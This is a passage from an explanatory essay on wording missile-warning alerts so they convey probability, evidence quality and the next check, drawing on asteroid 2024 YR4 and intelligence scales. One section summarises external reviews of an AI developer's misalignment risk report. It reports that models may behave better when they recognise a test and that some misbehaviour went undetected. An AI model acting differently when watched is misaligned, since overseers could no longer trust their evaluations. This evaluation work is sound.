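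Operators in a crisis would also feel stronger emotions than a student who loses two points for a wrong answer. Researchers writing in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs asked people to imagine a major military escalation against their own side. Of the military respondents, 89 percent expected to feel high levels of anger, but only 29 percent expected high levels of fear. The researchers warn that angry people are more willing to take risks. However, the respondents were predicting their feelings in an imaginary situation.

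Exercises may affect operators' responses more than any of this. A crew that regularly practises responding to simulated attacks gets used to treating an attack on the screen as genuine, but it also learns from live alarms to assume they are false. No experiment shows which habit the crew would follow if an unexpected alarm reported hundreds of missiles, rather than the five that Petrov saw.

Researchers could learn more by giving trained crews a false alarm without telling them it was a test. But people might act on it, as an employee in Hawaii did in 2018 when he mistook an exercise for an attack.

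## Forms in which an alert can state its confidence

With no real attacks on record, an operator has to judge an alarm partly from the wording of the alert. In the basic example, an alarm from one sensor has a likelihood ratio of 990 and the prior probability of attack is 1 in 100,000, so the chance of attack is about 1 percent. Designers can make that result look alarming or trivial by changing only how the alert presents it.

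### One alarm in six forms

The reading times below assume four words a second, an ordinary speed for silent reading. They don't include the time an operator needs to work out what the alert means.

| Form | The basic alarm | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Single grade | Missile attack: low confidence. | 1 second |
| Percentage | Probability of missile attack: 1 percent. | 2 seconds |
| Range | Probability of missile attack: between 0.1 and 9 percent. | 2 seconds |
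| Odds with the assumed prior | This alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the odds were 1 to 100,000 before it, they are now about 1 to 100. | 7 seconds |
| Count | Of 100 alarms like this one, about 1 would be a real attack. | 3 seconds |
| Probability and evidence quality | Probability of missile attack: 1 percent. Quality of evidence: weak. One sensor only; the prior is an assumption. | 5 seconds |

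A grade works well when a procedure attaches a fixed action to it. But the word alone doesn't show what the designers were grading, which is why the Soviet grade of "highest" was so hard to interpret in 1983.

The percentage is given for a named event, and officials can compare it directly with a threshold for action. But it doesn't show the prior, so an officer who knows that relations have just broken down can't tell how much to adjust the figure. It also doesn't show how much the probability has changed since yesterday, when it was a thousandth of a percent.

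An alert can give a range to show that its answer depends on an assumption, in this case a daily prior between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. The range takes the sensor's error rates as given and leaves out unlisted faults, though readers may think it covers every kind of doubt. A hurried reader can also pick whichever end fits what they already believed.

Stating the odds is the only one of these forms that lets officials use their own prior, which they multiply by 990. It also takes the longest to read, and officials may have to do the arithmetic in the middle of the night. A printed card listing the results for five or six priors would remove most of that work.

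A count out of 100 makes it clear that nearly all such alarms are false, but it sounds like a record of past alarms, and nobody has seen 100 alarms of this kind.

Adding a rating of evidence quality helps to distinguish between two situations in which the estimated probability is 1 percent. In one, several sensors have reported and little more evidence will arrive. In the other, a radar reading could raise the probability to 91 percent or lower it to almost zero within ten minutes. Readers may wrongly treat a rating of "weak" as a reason to lower the estimate, although weak evidence can also mean that the true risk is higher.

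### Separating likelihood from confidence

US intelligence analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. This rule comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Likelihood refers to the event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgement, such as the amount and quality of the source material. If the two were combined, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is very unlikely", a tired reader might notice only "high confidence" and "attack".

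The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, makes a similar distinction in its 2010 guidance to authors. Both organisations tie their likelihood words to percentages, but the percentages differ.

| Likelihood term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
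| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |

Intelligence analysts call a 60 percent chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". An alert sent to people in different professions should therefore include the number beside the phrase.

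Neither scale suits very rare events. The basic alarm raises the probability of attack from 0.001 percent to 0.98 percent, and both figures fall in the IPCC's bottom band. Both are also below the lowest percentage in Directive 203, where the nearest phrase is "almost no chance". A warning centre that used either scale would describe the risk in the same words before and after the alarm, even though the alarm made an attack nearly a thousand times more probable.

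According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive told analysts to give a level of confidence but didn't define the levels, and agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 version lists what confidence may rest on but still doesn't define "high" or "low".

The IPCC's method is more explicit. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels. The guidance warns against reading these levels as probabilities. It also reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and asks authors to explain why they included them. An attack warning from a single sensor would surely qualify as a matter of major concern.

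A missile-warning centre could define its ratings of evidence quality in terms of its sensors. "Weak" might mean one sensor, "moderate" two sensors that share some equipment or software, and "strong" two sensors that work on different physical principles and have well-measured error rates. Operators could then check the rating against the sensor displays instead of guessing what the designers meant.

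US missile-warning officers use a coarser scale. About four minutes into a missile's flight, they report "no", "medium" or "high" confidence. The grade combines how likely an attack is with how good the evidence is, so "high" can cover very different probabilities of attack, as with the old NORAD rule that Blair described.

Three confidence levels are enough for the grade's main purpose, which is to determine whether officers call the president. But the president then has to make a different decision based on the same word, such as "high". "High, satellite only" would take one more second to say and would help a great deal.

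### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers give the public a single grade for the threat from an asteroid and explain what usually happens next. The grade comes from the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. According to NASA, the scale measures both the likelihood and the consequences of an impact, but not how much time is left. Level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that would destroy a local area, and levels 8 to 10 mean that a collision is certain.

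Combining likelihood and consequence in one grade loses information. Under the Torino scale's published wording, a small asteroid stays at level 3 whether its chance of hitting is 1 percent or 90 percent. The public can still use a combined grade to judge how much attention a threat deserves. It would be less suitable for an official weighing a response, because the official would also consider the consequences separately and so count them twice.

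The early wording also frightened people. Richard Binzel, who created the scale, complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that warnings of extremely unlikely impacts had done the opposite of what he intended, and a NASA manager worried about the damage to astronomers' credibility. The 2005 revision put more emphasis on the likely outcome. Binzel compared it with hurricane forecasts, which change as tracking data come in, and Rayl (2005) quotes him as saying that further tracking almost always brings the level down to 0. The descriptions of levels 1 to 4 now include this expectation.

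The revised scale had a serious test in 2025. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, on 27 December 2024 and found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The figures below are from Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

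| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Just over 1% |
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| Late February | 0.004% |

The 3.1 percent was the highest impact probability NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a peak of 2.8 percent, from the agency's own calculation, and describes the rise and fall in probability as an expected pattern.

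The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise before it drops to zero. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day it could hit form a line 100 Earth-widths long, all equally likely, with the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 32 widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. The next observation may rule out the part of the line where the Earth is, which would reduce the chance to zero.

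A rising probability is therefore no reason to expect a further rise. If the figures are calibrated, 3 of every 300 asteroids that reach 1 percent will hit the Earth. At most 100 of the 300 can reach 3 percent, because otherwise more than 3 would have to hit. Of those that do reach 3 percent, 97 in 100 will miss. If an alert gave only the latest number, the public would have to work this out for themselves during the three worst weeks.

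NASA also announced when more evidence would come. Moonlight had interrupted observations for a week, but telescopes could follow the asteroid until April, after which it would be too faint to observe until about June 2028. In late February, the asteroid still had a 1.7 percent chance of hitting the Moon. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations a year later ruled out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

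The astronomers' formal procedure began at a probability of 1 percent, about the same as in the basic missile example, though missile crews have minutes instead of years and may face deliberate deception. Two days after the asteroid's probability crossed that threshold, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office. Because the threshold had been set beforehand, nobody had to argue during the scare about whether 1 percent justified a warning.

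### A low risk and a weak test

Evidence quality matters just as much when the message is that no catastrophe is expected. AI developers now publish assessments of whether their models could cause a catastrophe. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The report grades its claims in words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

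METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

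These findings are consistent because the first is about likelihood and the second is about the quality of the evidence. Bayes' rule shows how the two are related. Suppose 95 percent of safe models pass a set of tests. If 80 percent of dangerous models also pass, passing cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.2. If only 5 percent of dangerous models pass, it cuts the odds by a factor of 19. With the weaker tests, most of the reason to believe the risk is low has to come from other evidence, in this case the models' limited abilities, which will no longer be reassuring as the models improve.

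METR had already raised the doubt about detection in March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. Models might behave better when they recognise a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Anthropic's August report lists a similar possibility among its limitations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so the risk is hard to bound even a few months ahead.

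The October reviewers' evidence also had limits, which they stated at the start. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their text, though it redacted nothing. Readers can use these disclosures to judge the review as well as the report.

In November, a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A single overall grade of "low" would have hidden the second finding.

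### When a low probability is enough to act

Whether 1 percent is low depends on what someone proposes to do about it. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no event, M the extra loss from failing to act when there is one, and p the probability of the event. The expected cost of acting needlessly is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × C

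p × (M + C) > C

p > C ÷ (C + M)

With costs of 1 and 50, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent.

| Cost of needless action | Cost of missed event | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |

Only the ratio matters, so the losses can be in any unit. M should include only the loss that the action would prevent. For example, waking a commander may save several minutes but doesn't stop a missile, so M is the value of those minutes.

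Quick, reversible steps have a low threshold because C is small. An officer can look at the raw sensor data, ask whether anyone is running a test, or telephone another command post, and loses only a little time if the alarm is false. These steps also tend to change p, so the officer makes the next decision with better information. If p is 1 percent after the basic alarm, a step is justified when its value in a real attack is more than about 100 times the harm it does in a false alarm.

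Some steps only look reversible. The ten fighters that took off during the false alarm of November 1979 could land again, but an adversary who saw bombers and command aircraft preparing to fly might have started its own preparations. C has to include that risk. It should also include the risk that frequent false alarms may make the crew respond more slowly next time.

An alert could state the break-even prior, which is the lowest odds of an attack before the alarm that would justify acting on it. Its designers then wouldn't have to choose a prior themselves. If failing to act before an attack is 50 times as bad as acting needlessly, the odds of an attack must be at least 1 to 50 after the alarm. Since the alarm multiplies the odds by 990, they must have been at least 1 to 49,500 before it. An official who thought before the alarm that the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 should therefore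 take the step, while one who thought it was 1 in 100,000 should not.

### A hearing for grave risks

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the greater the potential damage from an event, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and that people often forget how low this threshold should be. He was writing about public debate on AI, but his main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

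Price's principle follows from the formula if the action is a hearing. Listening to an engineer takes only an hour, so C is tiny compared with seven lives, and a probability far below 1 in 100 would have been enough to justify it.

An obvious objection is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. Only the first point applies to warning systems. There is more reason to investigate an alert from a satellite with a measured false-alarm rate than a warning from an anonymous caller. But a centre that investigated every one-in-a-million signal would have less time for other signals.

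Price also quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions set their standards of proof. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. A missile-warning system needs the emergency room's standard for calling the commander and the court's standard, or a stricter one, for launching missiles. An alert that gives only one grade encourages people to use one standard for both decisions.

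### When both errors are catastrophic

The formula helps least with the decision people worry about most, whether to launch nuclear missiles in response to an alert, because nobody can measure how much worse one mistake would be than the other. If a leader launches because of a false alarm, the launch starts a nuclear war. If the leader doesn't launch and the attack is real, the country may lose its land-based missiles. The threshold for launching is 50 percent if the two mistakes are considered equally bad, and 99 percent if a needless launch is considered 100 times worse.

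In a nuclear attack, M is only the difference that launching in return would make, perhaps by destroying weapons not yet fired. It excludes the destruction of the cities that the incoming missiles are about to hit, because launching doesn't save them. C is a war that would otherwise not have happened. This suggests a threshold close to 100 percent, unless a government believes that it would lose much of its ability to deter or limit the war if its missiles were destroyed.

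The probability isn't reliable enough for such a threshold either. In the basic example, two independent sensors give a probability of 91 percent. A leader who launches on that figure must believe that a needless launch is at most about ten times as bad as failing to launch in a real attack. If the sensors share an unlisted fault, the true probability could be a few percent. Leaders may find it useful in peacetime to work out what the formula would require them to believe, but they can't rely on it to decide what to do in the last ten minutes.

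### What the alert should contain

An alert should give the reader a probability, the reasons to doubt it, and the time at which better evidence will arrive. ODNI's Directive 203 already asks for much of this in written intelligence. It requires analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change the judgement. The table adapts those requirements to the basic alarm, in a case where a radar could confirm it.

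| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Possible missile attack: about 1 percent, 1,000 times the usual level. Evidence weak: one satellite. Radar can check by 02:14. |
| Observed | Heat like that of a rocket engine, from a known missile field, at 02:05. |
| Independent sensors | One satellite has reported. No radar can see the area yet. |
| Known imitators | Announced test launch: no. Test data on live system: no. Sunlight on high cloud: possible. |
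| Assumed prior | 1 in 100,000 today (duty commander's figure). At 1 in 10,000, the result would be 9 percent. |
| Unfamiliar input | None detected, but the check misses many new kinds of signal. |
| Next evidence | Radar detection by 02:14 would mean 91 percent, and no detection 0.01 percent. |

The "observed" field describes heat, not an attack. The software can detect the heat with near certainty and still have little basis for judging whether a war has begun, because, according to Agahi, telling a launch from a real threat takes political and military context that AI systems may lack.

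Grouping sensor reports by independent source guards against double counting. Five launch reports from one satellite should appear as one source, together with any intelligence report that relies on that satellite's alarm. In the list of other events that could produce the same signals, each entry should show whether someone has checked it. Engineers can add to this list after every false alarm, but it will never be complete, so the alert also needs a field for unfamiliar input, even though current methods for filling it in are poor.

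The last field may be the most useful because it gives the operator a reason to wait and a time after which waiting is no longer sensible. It also commits everyone to an interpretation of the radar result before anyone has an interest in explaining it away. The field's two figures assume that the radar would detect a missile 99 percent of the time and that its errors are independent of the satellite's. If the radar has gaps in its coverage, its failure to detect a missile is weaker evidence that there is none, and the lower figure must be raised.

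Each update should explain what has changed. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth fell from 3.1 to 1.5 percent overnight, NASA attributed the drop to new observations, so readers didn't have to wonder whether someone had made a mistake. Warning centres should also write the cancellation message in advance. After Hawaii's false missile alert, staff had to write theirs while people were sheltering.

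### Keeping the caveats attached

An alert gets shorter as people pass it up the chain of command. The crew reads the whole screen, the command post hears two sentences by telephone, and the president may get one. People who summarize an alert often cut statements of uncertainty first, because the summary still sounds complete without them.

Procedures should therefore forbid anyone to pass on less than the full summary line, which gives the probability, the evidence rating and the time of the next check. The probability and the evidence rating stay in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires. Software that forwards alerts should copy the line exactly. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how much doubt can disappear when a language model turns a weak finding into a finished document.

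A short heading can state both a conclusion and doubts about the method behind it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the October review in a ten-word heading, reporting that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. The heading omits the reason the risk is low, which is the models' limited capabilities, and a reader who returns to it in a year will need that reason most.

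Designers can use a simple test to check whether people can relay an alert accurately. One person reads the alert for ten seconds and describes it by telephone to a second person, who describes it to a third. The third person writes down the probability of attack, the number of independent sensors and what to wait for. If the answers are wrong, the alert should be reworded, even if it looked clear on screen.

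### Objections to a fuller alert

Officers can read the summary in five seconds. The whole table has about 110 words and takes just under half a minute, a noticeable part of the four minutes before US crews give their first assessment, but crews can learn much of it before an alarm. They can learn the imitators in training and the prior at the start of a shift. Details can also save time. In June 1980, officers recognised the false alarm within minutes largely because they could see that no sensor had detected a missile.

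People might also ignore a low number. Many take 1 percent to mean "no", and a tired officer who hears it might do nothing. Comparing the figure with its usual level helps, and in the road-salting experiment people made better decisions when they saw a probability alongside the advice. The best protection is probably for officials to agree in peacetime on a fixed list of steps for each level, so that 1 percent automatically leads to a telephone call. Exaggerating the number would get attention only until the crew noticed the exaggeration.

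When a probability has no track record behind it, the alert should give it to one significant figure and state the prior beside it. A figure such as "0.98 percent" is falsely precise if the prior could be wrong by a factor of ten. Replacing the number with "low" or "medium" doesn't remove the uncertainty, because somebody still has to decide which signals get which word, and the reader can no longer see how. Price says of risk management in general that probabilities are often rough and disputed, but that there is nothing better to work with when a choice is unavoidable. If officials can't agree on any prior, the alert can give the likelihood ratio and the break-even prior and omit the probability. If engineers can't defend the false-alarm rate either, they should report the observation and the sensors and give no figure.

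The complaint that caveats shift blame to the operator is harder to answer. A manufacturer can list twenty possible faults, look responsible for doing so, and claim after a disaster that it warned everyone. One safeguard is to allow a caveat only if it changes the probability or gives the operator something to check. This rule would allow "Sunlight on high cloud: possible", because someone can check the angle of the sun, but not "results may be inaccurate". Another safeguard is to record who supplied each figure, so that engineers are accountable for the error rates and a named official for the prior. Directive 203 similarly forbids analysts from avoiding a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.
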